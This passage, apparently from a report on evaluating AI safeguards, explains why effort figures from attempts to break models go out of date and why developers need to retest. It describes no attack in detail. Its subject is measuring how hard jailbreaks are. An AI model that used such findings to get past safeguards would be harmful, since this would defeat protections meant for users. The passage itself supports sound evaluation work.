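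Effort figures also go out of date. Lower limits do so fastest, because someone may publish a better attack the day after testers fail to break a model, whereas a successful break remains true of the version tested. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out and to revise its methods periodically, and the AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment. A developer who keeps citing an effort ratio should rerun the comparison when the safeguards change or an important new technique appears. Both models need retesting, because a new technique may make one much easier to break and hardly affect the other. The developer therefore has to keep a working copy of the predecessor, with its original safeguards, for as long as it cites the ratio.
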